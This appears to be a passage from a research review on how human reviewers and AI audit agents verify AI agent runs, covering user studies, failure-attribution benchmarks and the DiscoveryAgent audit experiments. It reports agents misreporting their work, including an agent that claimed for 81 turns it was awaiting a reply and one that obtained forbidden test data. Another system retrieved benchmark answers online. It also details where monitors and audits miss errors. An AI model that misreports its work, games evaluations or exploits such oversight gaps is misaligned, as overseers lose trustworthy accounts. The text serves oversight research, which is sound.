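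Interviews that Suh and colleagues held before building Atlas also suggest that knowing what a result should look like matters a great deal. One researcher discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another had the expertise to find a result suspicious, and so caught a single faulty line of code that had invalidated the experiment. A third understood the sequence of the run correctly and confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but only later discovered an error in how the agent had carried it out.

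A better display can sometimes lead people to suspect a problem. Six of the researchers continued to use Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the decision tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

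## User studies of verification: judging whether a run's result is correct

The quizzes on VibeTrace and AgentGUI suggest that a clearer display helps people find out what an agent did, but judging whether its answer is correct is a different task. In one run, an agent had to calculate how much four adults and a student would save by buying annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art instead of paying for five separate visits. It answered $195, but the correct figure was $265. A reader can follow every step of such a run and still accept the wrong figure, unless she knows the right prices or looks them up.

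That run comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies of how well people verify the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents. Several of the researchers had helped build Magentic-UI, which makes their mostly unflattering results more credible.

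### Errors people missed with an ordinary trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. The display listed the planned steps, described each action, summarised groups of actions and kept screenshots. Participants could also watch the browser live, edit the plan, take over or try again, so they reviewed the agent's work both during and after the run.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
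|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault. They count failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't measure the share of the agent's errors that people missed. The agent's most common error on the aquarium task was estimating a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, which it did in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

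In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. A comprehension quiz about the log would not have caught this mistake, because the participant had understood the log correctly.

Other participants noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this rather defeated the point, but said "I'm just gonna trust it."

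Participants also disagreed about what a correct result was. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. On the recipe task, one person saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes but accepted the result, applying a lower standard than the experimenters did. The experimenters accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so stricter marking would have produced more failures.

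### Three summaries of a finished run

Participants found the ordinary trace long and repetitive. For the second study, the team therefore designed three ways to summarise a run:

- The flowchart draws the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- The citation design explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- The specification lists the requirements an answer has to meet and ticks those the agent met, then lists the assumptions the agent made, such as that the family will bring no guests to the museum.

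Participants reviewed runs after the fact, imagining that they had set a task, gone away and come back to a finished run. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. Each participant judged three runs with each design, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. They could call the result correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. The full trace was always available next to the summary.

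| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per run | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The order of the designs is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The top row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 verdicts, so only six verdicts separate the best design from the worst. Each design was also tested on a different set of three runs. The table would look the same if all three designs worked equally well but the errors in the flowchart runs were harder to spot.

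The scoring also differed between designs. The team counted "too little information" as a correct verdict for both wrong answers in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

People spent about a third longer on a run with the specification than with either of the other designs. They also went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that the specification took the run out of context. They may have caught more errors because they had a list of what to check, or because the specification confused them enough that they looked for themselves.

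When participants ranked the designs by overall preference, the specification came first on average and the ordinary trace last. But when eight of them ranked the designs by how well each would help them check an answer, the ordinary trace came first because of its detail.

### A redesigned display and its effect on confidence

For the third study, the team built a new display around the specification and linked it to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if neither was clear. Clicking a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot.

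Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, with a soft limit of five minutes per run.

The team reports its results as effect sizes, which express a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. The basic measure is Cohen's *d*:

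*d* = (average with the new display − average with the ordinary trace) / standard deviation

Cohen's *d* is slightly too large in small samples. Hedges' *g* corrects for this by multiplying *d* by about 1 − 3/(4*f* − 1), where *f* is the number of results in both groups minus two. For example, participants who correctly caught an error took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 seconds with the new display. The average with the new display was 41 seconds lower and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so *d* is −0.67. With 13 such verdicts in each group, *f* is 24, the correction is 0.97 and *g* is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

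| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all verdicts | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors correctly caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, wrong answers accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

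Each interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and these intervals are very wide. The new display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. Only the interval in the last row excludes zero, and only barely, with a lower limit of 0.01. That limit is uncertain because the team calculated it as if the two averages came from separate groups, although the same 12 people supplied both.

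The rise from 72.9% to 77.1% is two more correct verdicts out of 48. The reported averages are precise enough to work out where those two came from.

| Answer and verdict | Verdicts, ordinary trace | Verdicts, new display | Confidence, ordinary trace | Confidence, new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, caught | 13 | 13 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 | 11 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
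| Right answer, accepted | 22 | 24 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Right answer, rejected | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | none |

Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's only gain was that they rejected no right answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace. A reviewer who wants fewer false alarms might welcome that, but participants still missed 11 wrong answers with the new display.

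The confidence results are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). A manager could therefore have asked for a second check of low-confidence acceptances. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so low confidence no longer helped identify the wrong acceptances. These averages come from 11 to 24 verdicts each, and a larger study might well find a smaller change. But the evidence so far suggests that the new display made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

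The researchers wrote the ticks, highlights and notes by hand, based on the agent's trace rather than the facts. Where the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the new display gave it a green tick. The display therefore repeated some of the agent's mistakes more prominently, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Software that produced the ticks automatically would add mistakes of its own, which the study could not measure.

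Participants could also use a web browser without restriction, and many did the task again themselves. The team points out that this may have reduced the difference between the two displays. It also means that the catch rate of 13 of 24 doesn't measure trace reading alone. People who had only the trace would probably have caught fewer errors.

### Why a reasonable process passes for a correct result

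When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often justified this by writing that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and that he would therefore believe the result. Another thought he could have followed a similar process himself.

The team concludes that a reasonable-looking process leads people to accept wrong results. A reader sees that the agent's steps match what she would have done and infers that the answer is right. But an agent can make a mistake in any step of a sound plan. For example, it might correctly plan to find the ticket prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes, but then read the wrong price. A flowchart shows the plan but hides much of the execution, which would explain why people caught the fewest errors with it.

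A reasonable-looking process is weaker evidence that a result is correct when wrong runs often look reasonable too. Suppose an agent gets 60% of its tasks right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of all runs look reasonable and are right, while 32% look reasonable and are wrong. Seeing a reasonable process should therefore raise a reader's confidence only from 60% to about 64% (57/89). These numbers are invented, but agents that write fluent plans may well produce many wrong runs that look reasonable.

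Data from real coding sessions show a similar result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far agents departed from their stated plans in 2,646 sessions and checked whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. They found no association (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is a rough test, because developers also change correct code. Still, reviewers of these sessions would have had no good reason to feel reassured because an agent had stuck to its plan.

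A trace also doesn't show what the agent failed to look for. In one run from the second study, the agent reported that no gym within 200 metres of a park in New York offered classes before 7 a.m., but three did. In the third study, the agent reported that no film met a list of conditions, although one did. When asked which of Apple's directors had not held a senior executive post when they joined the board, it named one person instead of three. Every entry in such a trace may be true, because the mistake is a search the agent never made. One participant said, "We can only validate by the path they go through." Every participant in the third study felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough.

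The list of assumptions was meant to help with this, and participants praised it. An assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington State" reminds the reader that another choice was possible and might have changed the price. But someone has to think of the alternatives first, and in these studies the researchers did that.

People's own explanations are limited evidence for the mechanism, because participants also cited a reasonable process when they accepted a right answer. None of the three studies kept the result the same while varying how orderly the process looked. Looking at the process also sometimes helped. In a run about hikes recommended by people with children, one participant caught the error because he saw that the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children.

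The decisive evidence is sometimes in the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A human reader who found that evidence could have used it. However, the team used an AI model to label the runs and told it that each one had failed, which makes a contradiction easier to spot.

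### Oversight while the agent is still working

Two further studies tested people who oversaw an agent while it worked. Their results don't transfer directly to reading a stored trace, because participants could intervene and had just seen the task unfold. But if people miss errors even then, a reviewer reading the trace a week later has little reason to expect to do better.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks: two in which the agent's code was correct, two in which it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two in which it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the checks. Participants had to get the code to pass the checks before they could finish. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions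 and did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the team had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it (for example, 4.12 and 4.30 in the first of the two rounds).

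Few of them had simply skipped the checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory checks, such as running the code or asking the agent to look it over. The team traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some additional checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
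| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. One task was to total a gym member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed that defect. On another task, the agent's code merged back-to-back classes, and only one of 12 people fixed that defect. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends as much on which six defects the team chose as on the participants.

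After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. More of their checks addressed a specific risk, though they did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed, even though the feedback had shown many of them that it was misplaced.

Participants also seemed more alert after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers of reliable agents could miss more defects, because they would see a long series of good runs before each bad one.

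People who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. This fits the Atlas interviews, in which researchers described how knowing what a result should look like helped people catch mistakes.

In the other study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how person and agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected one they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not improve people's interventions to the same extent.

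Interviews suggested this was partly because people stepped in when they could recognise that their judgement was needed, and having a stop button was not enough. In a live view, the refund agent's $180 payment would look like any other. The manager would intervene only if something showed her at that moment that the payment lacked a required approval.

### Checking the result instead of the trace

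The participant with the garlic puffs could have found the error in a few seconds by looking at the cart. Some of the evidence above suggests that people judge a run much better when they examine what the agent produced or changed, and use the trace only to decide where to look.

The clearest figures come from the coding study. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks (74%) where they produced evidence that exposed it, usually by running the code on a well-chosen example. They fixed it in only two of the other 36 tasks (6%). Part of this gap reflects skill, because participants chose what to test, and someone who thinks of the right test probably also understands the code better. But part of it arises because a total of $50 that should be zero is hard to dismiss, whereas a reader can't tell from a summary alone whether the code handles refunds as described.

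Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, argue that existing tools reduce verification to passive reading, and built a system that reopens the live web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position preserved. If an agent searched for the cheapest flat in the wrong location, the user can see the location in the search box, correct it and get the right list without starting again.

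The researchers labelled 96 runs by hand, which took about 20 hours, to find out how much of a trace is needed to check an answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. The rest were mostly scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. An AI model then selected the relevant pages automatically. About 80% of the pages it selected were ones the researchers had marked as evidence, and it found about 86% of all the evidence pages.

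In a study with 14 people, Zhang and colleagues found that the system reduced time and perceived effort on tasks that people completed correctly. This doesn't establish that people reached correct verdicts more often, because the comparison leaves out the tasks they got wrong. The system also starts from pages the agent visited, so its evidence would not include a gym that the agent never looked up. Unlike a screenshot, though, a live page lets the user run another search.

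Agents could also benefit from checking their beliefs against the environment. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only those reports might have blamed a slow coworker. Checking the user list or the message's recipient would have revealed the mistake. The team counts such checks among the safeguards that would have applied to most of the failures in its sample.

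But people with access to the real world can still misjudge a result. The participants in the third Magentic-UI study had a browser and still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Like the people who reran the supplied example in the coding study, they could test the result but did not test the part that was wrong.

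Direct checks also take time. Several participants in the third study said they would not check so thoroughly in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. If a reviewer has to redo the whole task, the agent has saved her no work. The correct answer may also have changed since the run. When the Magentic-UI team prepared its tasks, it had to allow for answers that had changed since other researchers first published the questions. A manager who looks up a ticket price a week after the run may reject an answer that was right at the time.

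For the $180 refund, she can check the result by opening the payment system and confirming that the money went to the right customer. This protects her against an agent that reports a payment it never made. She can't use it to check whether the agent obeyed the approval rule, because the customer's balance is the same whether a manager approved the refund beforehand, approved it afterwards or never saw it.

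## Tests of AI assistants that search the record for the reviewer

To find out whether anybody approved the $180 refund in advance, the manager has to check the record. She can read a five-step trace in a minute. If the run had lasted three days and produced thousands of lines of code, she might instead use an audit agent, an AI system that searches the record of another system's run and answers a reviewer's questions about it. She could ask which policy page the refund agent read, and the audit agent would return the text with a pointer to its entry in the record.

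*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with audit agents, one without human reviewers and one with them. The team's own system for scientific research, also called DiscoveryAgent, works on one hypothesis per round. In each round, a directing agent sends queries to other agents, which write code or search the literature. After every query, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far and the settings, along with a human-readable version. It also keeps every version of the code, labelled by round and query. An audit agent can therefore start from a claim in the final report, find the round that dealt with it, and open the query and code behind it. In both experiments, the audit agents could read and search these files but could not change them or rerun the research.

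### Checking 50 claims against the record

For the experiment without human reviewers, the team used three AI systems that had each built a program for sorting variable stars by type. These were DiscoveryAgent, the commercial research system Kosmos, and a general coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue. The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and used an AI model to falsify 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections of 25. The falsifications included altered numbers, exaggerated effects, omitted caveats, and descriptions of validations that never took place.

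An auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, then received the 50 claims and the system's record. It labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as catching a false claim. The team scored the labels with a measure called F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *a* + *m*)

Here *c* is the number of false claims caught, *a* the number of sound claims wrongly flagged, and *m* the number of false claims missed. These invented counts show how it behaves when 25 of 50 claims are false:

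| Auditor's labels | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm and one miss | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Flags every claim | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Flags very few claims | 4 | 1 | 21 | 0.27 |

With DiscoveryAgent's record, the auditor's average F1 was 0.965, or about two mistakes in 50 claims. It scored lower with the records of Kosmos and the coding agent. Two lower-tier models, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, did nearly as well with DiscoveryAgent's record but lost more accuracy with the other two records.

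The team also gave GPT-5.6-Sol the reports without any record. Its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent's report, 0.135 for Kosmos's and 0.315 for the coding agent's. This control makes it unlikely that the auditor recognised the false claims by their wording. The low scores don't mean that it reasoned badly, because "uncertain" is often the right label without a record, and F1 counts it as a miss. The framework of Nian and colleagues has a separate result for questions that the record can't settle, and an audit agent needs one too.

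A score of 0.965 may also give too favourable an impression of everyday use, because half of the claims in the test were false. If 25 of 50 claims are false, an auditor that catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones raises about 25 flags, of which 24 are right. If only two of the 50 are false, the same auditor raises about four flags, and the reviewer has to reject two of them.

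### Evidence that was present but hard to find

Some of the auditor's mistakes are more informative than its average score. Queen and colleagues describe four false claims that the auditor sometimes or always missed, even though the record contained the evidence against them.

| Record | What the team falsified | Where the evidence was | Audits that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Raised the share of data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7% | In a separate output that the data summary pointed to | 3 of 6 |
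| Kosmos | Lowered the confusion rate between two rare star types from 43% to 34% | In notebook output, outside the main results table | 5 of 9 |
| Coding agent | Removed a warning that the same data had served to choose the model and to evaluate it | Spread over separate experiments | 0 of 3 |
| Coding agent | Inflated the scores for rare star types | In summaries that mixed figures from several versions of the model | 7 of 9 |

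A developer could fairly have called each record complete on the point in question. The auditor failed because it had to follow a pointer, combine entries from several places or work out which version a figure belonged to. The same tasks make a long log hard for a person to review. These cases support the objection to treating record fidelity as a stand-in for interpretability.

The removed warning was probably the hardest case partly because an auditor has to work out from the experiments that the report should have contained a warning, whereas it can check a false number by finding the true one.

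DiscoveryAgent's better organisation may not have caused the whole difference. The three systems had done different research and written different reports, so the auditor checked different claims for each. The team had AI graders rate the difficulty of the falsified claims afterwards, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among claims of similar difficulty. But DiscoveryAgent's developers designed the test, and it covers only one research task. A cleaner test would put DiscoveryAgent's own files unsorted into a single folder and have the same auditor check the same 50 claims again.

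### Reviewers with and without an audit agent

For the experiment with human reviewers, the team took an unfinished DiscoveryAgent run on predicting how mutations affect proteins. Audit agents wrote up the run as a research paper, and AI models proposed 75 errors to insert into it. The team removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time available. An AI model then inserted the remaining 36 into the paper.

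Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper as they would for a conference. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but were told not to use AI tools. The other four had the paper, the code, the checkpoints and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
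| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |

The paper describes this result as both a 14-fold and a nine-fold improvement. The first figure compares the number of planted errors found per person (3.50/0.25), and the second compares the share of findings that matched a planted error (42.4%/4.8%). The second ratio is smaller because the group with audit agents also reported more findings overall.

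Both ratios depend on a single success in the group without audit agents. If those four people had found one more planted error between them, the ratio of 14 would have been 7. The difference between the groups is large enough to take seriously, but its size is very uncertain.

The abstract of *DiscoveryAgent* calls the errors in the 14-fold comparison "valid", which is a little misleading. The team counted only planted errors, using an AI judge to match each finding to the list of 36. The judge gave the same result in all five repetitions for 53 of the 54 findings. But nobody determined whether the 39 unmatched findings were false alarms or real flaws already in the original paper, so the study can't show how often the audit agents led reviewers to report errors that didn't exist.

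One group also had the checkpoints, an AI assistant to search them and permission to use AI, while the other had none of these. The planted errors misrepresented the code, the agents' logs or both, so the people who had only the code may have had no way to find some of them. Testing two more groups, one with the checkpoints but no AI assistant and one with an AI assistant but only the paper and code, would help separate the explanations. If people with the checkpoints alone found three errors each, the fuller record would explain most of the benefit, but if they found almost none, the assistant would matter more.

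Even with audit agents, reviewers found on average about 10% of the planted errors (3.5 of 36). The auditor that worked alone caught a far larger share, but it received a list of 50 claims and had to label every one. The human reviewers had to decide which sentences of a paper to question, and the team had removed the easy errors. Reviewers might do much better if the audit agent first listed every claim in the paper and checked each against the record, before they asked their own questions, but the experiment did not test this.

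### Agreement with the record and scientific truth

An auditor could do well in these experiments by noticing that the report and the record disagreed. This skill is useful because agents do misreport their own work, but a report can also be wrong when it matches the record.

In the third round of one of its genetics projects, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, genes that descend from a common ancestor gene by duplication. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as relatives. An accurate report of this method would have matched the code and the log, but the conclusion would still have been unsound. A later audit exposed the problem, but recognising it required knowledge of how biologists name genes.

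In the same project, DiscoveryAgent concluded that a group of influential genes contained unusually many potential drug targets. The researchers used a version of the audit agent that could run new analyses and found that the link weakened when they accounted for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene, although the result for small-molecule drugs held up. No entry in the original record contradicted the broader claim, because the original run had not made this check.

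The refund case has the same gap. If the agent's closing message is just "refund paid", the message matches the log, so the audit agent will notice the breach only if someone has asked it to check the approval rule.

### Naming the step that broke a run

Checking a listed claim is easier than finding where a run went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, while an agent can carry on after a bad decision whose effects appear only many steps later. Several benchmarks therefore test whether a model can identify the decisive step from the trace of a failed run.

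*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark of this kind. It contains failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each run, experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than guessing.

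*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 126 of these runs, giving them all of a run's steps at once, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same runs to test a small program, also called RecordRoute, that was trained on failures with known causes. The program compares the wording of the steps within a run and ranks them by how likely each is to be the decisive one.

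| Method | Right step as first choice | Right step among first three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 35% |
| Ranking steps from first to last | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43–45% | 67–73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45–48% | 78–79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–50% | 76–79% |
| RecordRoute | 37% | 78% |

The ranges for the language models come from repeated runs. With only 126 cases, the leading models' scores are too close to rank them. These scores are much better than the 14.2% from 2025 but aren't directly comparable with it, because CatchBench leaves out 58 of the original runs whose format and length differed from the rest.

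A reviewer who accepted a model's first choice would look for the fault in the wrong place about half the time. The runs average about nine steps, and a reviewer who read the model's first three choices would find the marked fault in more than three quarters of cases. If none of the three looked wrong, she would still need to read the remaining steps, but she might instead persuade herself that one of the three was wrong.

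Zhao and colleagues also had models read the trace step by step, or repeatedly decide which half of it contained the mistake. Neither method reliably improved on showing all the steps at once, which was best or tied for best for seven of ten models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini each scored exactly the same with all the steps shown at once as with repeated halving, but they named the same step under both methods in only about half of the runs.

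A low score on such a test may be the fault of the model or of the record, as Zhao and colleagues note of audit scores in general. Cutting each step to 1,500 characters may have removed the decisive evidence in some runs. Mahale's simulations also showed that reasonable definitions of the decisive step often give different answers, so a model may lose a point for an answer that some experts would accept. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to keep people involved in finding the causes of failures, and the newer scores are still low enough to justify that advice.

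### Planted errors and natural failures

RecordRoute's results also show how misleading tests with planted errors can be. Duan and colleagues tested it on Who&When Pro, a collection of 6,257 failed runs into which researchers had inserted errors, and it named the exact faulty step in about 91% of them. On natural failures, its accuracy was 37% in the CatchBench runs and 27% in TraceElephant, a collection that Chen and colleagues built to study missing inputs.

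This drop is partly because RecordRoute had far more planted failures to learn from, and partly because the TraceElephant runs are longer, at about 27 steps each compared with six. But the CatchBench runs have only about nine steps, so length can't explain much of the difference there.

Planted errors may also have a recognisable form. When Duan and colleagues masked the words that carried the content of each step, RecordRoute still found 87% of the planted errors. It was apparently relying heavily on features other than the subject matter. When they tested it on agent software that it had not seen in training, it found the right step in 49% of runs, no more than a rule that always names the last step. (Averaged across the eight kinds of software instead, it did better, at 55%.)

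Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case in their own data for a test that asked which of an agent's permissions were unnecessary for its task. In one of the six data sources, the necessary permission always came first in the list. A rule that kept the first permission and flagged the rest found all 510 unnecessary ones with no false alarms, without using the permissions' names or the task. The team also planted faults in real runs but did not count the results as evidence, partly because a trivial check could identify one set of the faults perfectly.

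The report-only control suggests that DiscoveryAgent's result of 0.965 isn't explained by the simplest version of this problem, because the false claims were hard to spot without the record. But the control doesn't show that the auditor would do as well on an agent's own misreports. It might do worse, because the model that checked agents' claims for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found support in the log far more often than a person did. A more capable model might do better, but it would need to be tested on claims that agents got wrong on their own.

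Duan and colleagues also found that a program can diagnose an error better from less text. After RecordRoute picked a step, a second program classified the type of error. RecordRoute identified the agent, the step and the error type all correctly in 77% of runs when the second program read only the chosen step, and in 69% when it read the whole trace. The chosen step typically contained about a fifth of the text. The errors were planted and the classifier was simple, but the result fits the cases that DiscoveryAgent's auditor missed, where relevant evidence lay among a lot of other material.

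### Reading many runs

All the runs in these failure benchmarks had failed, so the methods only had to locate the failure. A company with 10,000 runs first needs to know which ones deserve attention.

CatchBench tests whether programs can identify failed runs from a run's size and structure rather than its text. Each program's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 660 runs in which agents handled airline and retail requests, the best program scored 0.665 when given the complete trace, or about two correct rankings in three. That is too weak for a shop to rely on when deciding which refunds can go unchecked.

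On 376 runs of agents repairing software, the best supervised program scored about 0.83. But the failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and a program that used only run size and simple event counts scored 0.82. It scored 0.79 when given only the first quarter of each run. A reviewer could use such a program to choose early on which runs to look at, but it wouldn't give her any reason to think a particular decision was wrong.

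AI systems can also help with many runs by summarising them. *TraceSIR* (2026) presents a system that reads 50 failed runs of the same kind and writes one report on them. The paper tests it on 50 failures each from web research, customer service and software repair. Such a report might show a developer that the same tool caused trouble in 20 runs. But the system receives only failures, so the test does not measure whether it would notice those runs among thousands of successful ones.

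Reading logs can also expose problems that a good score would hide. DiscoveryAgent was told not to obtain the test data for the protein task, but during one audit, the audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. Anyone who saw only the resulting model's accuracy could have mistaken the leak for scientific progress. The team restored the checkpoint from before that round, blocked the relevant websites and let the research continue. It also excluded Kosmos from the comparison on this task because Kosmos had retrieved the benchmark's answers and scores from the internet.

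In this case, reconstruction led to a repair. The record was detailed enough to show when the download took place, and the saved state let the team discard the affected work without starting again. This is a single case, reported by the system's own developers, so it doesn't show how many similar leaks an audit agent would miss.

### Whether the reviewer can trust the audit agent

One objection is that the reviewer has only moved her trust from one AI system to another. If she couldn't rely on the refund agent's account of its work, she has no obvious reason to rely on the audit agent's account of that work.

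Supporters can reply that the reviewer can benefit from the search even if she considers the audit agent unreliable. The agent can cite the entry behind each claim, and she can check the claim herself as long as she opens the entry and can understand it. Suppose the agent reports that a research paper gives a coverage figure of 58.7% but the data show 44.3%. It may have searched hundreds of files to find this, but she can check it in a minute.

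This reply works well for errors that the audit agent reports. One participant in the DiscoveryAgent study disputed a numerical error the agent had reported by pointing to a figure in the paper. The agent then found that the two numbers measured different quantities and withdrew the claim. A reviewer who had accepted its first answer would have reported an error that didn't exist. An audit agent might also withdraw a correct claim when challenged, and Queen and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

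The reply is much weaker when the audit agent finds nothing wrong. If it labels a claim "supported" and cites one entry, the reviewer can confirm that the entry exists and fits the claim, but she can't tell from that entry whether another one contradicts it. *LEDGER*'s links have the same weakness. After the test-data leak, the team used audit agents to verify that there had been no further access. No single entry can prove that, so confidence in the result depends on how thoroughly the agents searched and whether the log would have captured another download.

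Agreement between two runs of an audit agent is weak evidence that their answer is correct. In one pair of CatchBench runs, Claude Opus 5 named the same step in 117 of 126 cases, but each run was right in only about 57, so at least 60 of the shared answers were wrong. Disagreement between runs is still a good reason to look more closely.

A second model from another company might make different mistakes. Queen and colleagues used Claude models to falsify the claims and GPT models to look for the falsifications, so that the auditor and the falsifier came from different model families. Zhao and colleagues warn that models from different companies can still share preferences and may agree for that reason.

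Reviewers also have to use the citations. In the Magentic-UI study, participants were more confident in wrong answers when a display marked requirements as met, and an audit agent's "supported" label could easily have the same effect. Neither DiscoveryAgent experiment measured how often reviewers opened the cited entries, how confident they were, or how often they accepted a wrong answer from the audit agent, so it is unknown how much overreliance the tool causes.

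A reviewer can reduce the risk by planting a few errors and checking whether the audit agent finds them, although an agent that finds planted errors may still miss natural ones. She can also ask the agent for evidence both for and against a claim, and for a list of the files it searched. For the refund, that list would show whether the agent had looked in the payment company's log as well as the shop's.

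## Investigations of real incidents: what the records allowed people to establish

In the experiments with audit agents, the researchers knew which claims were false because they had falsified them. People who investigate a real incident don't know this in advance, so they have to work out what to ask, obtain the right records, and decide when they have seen enough to answer.

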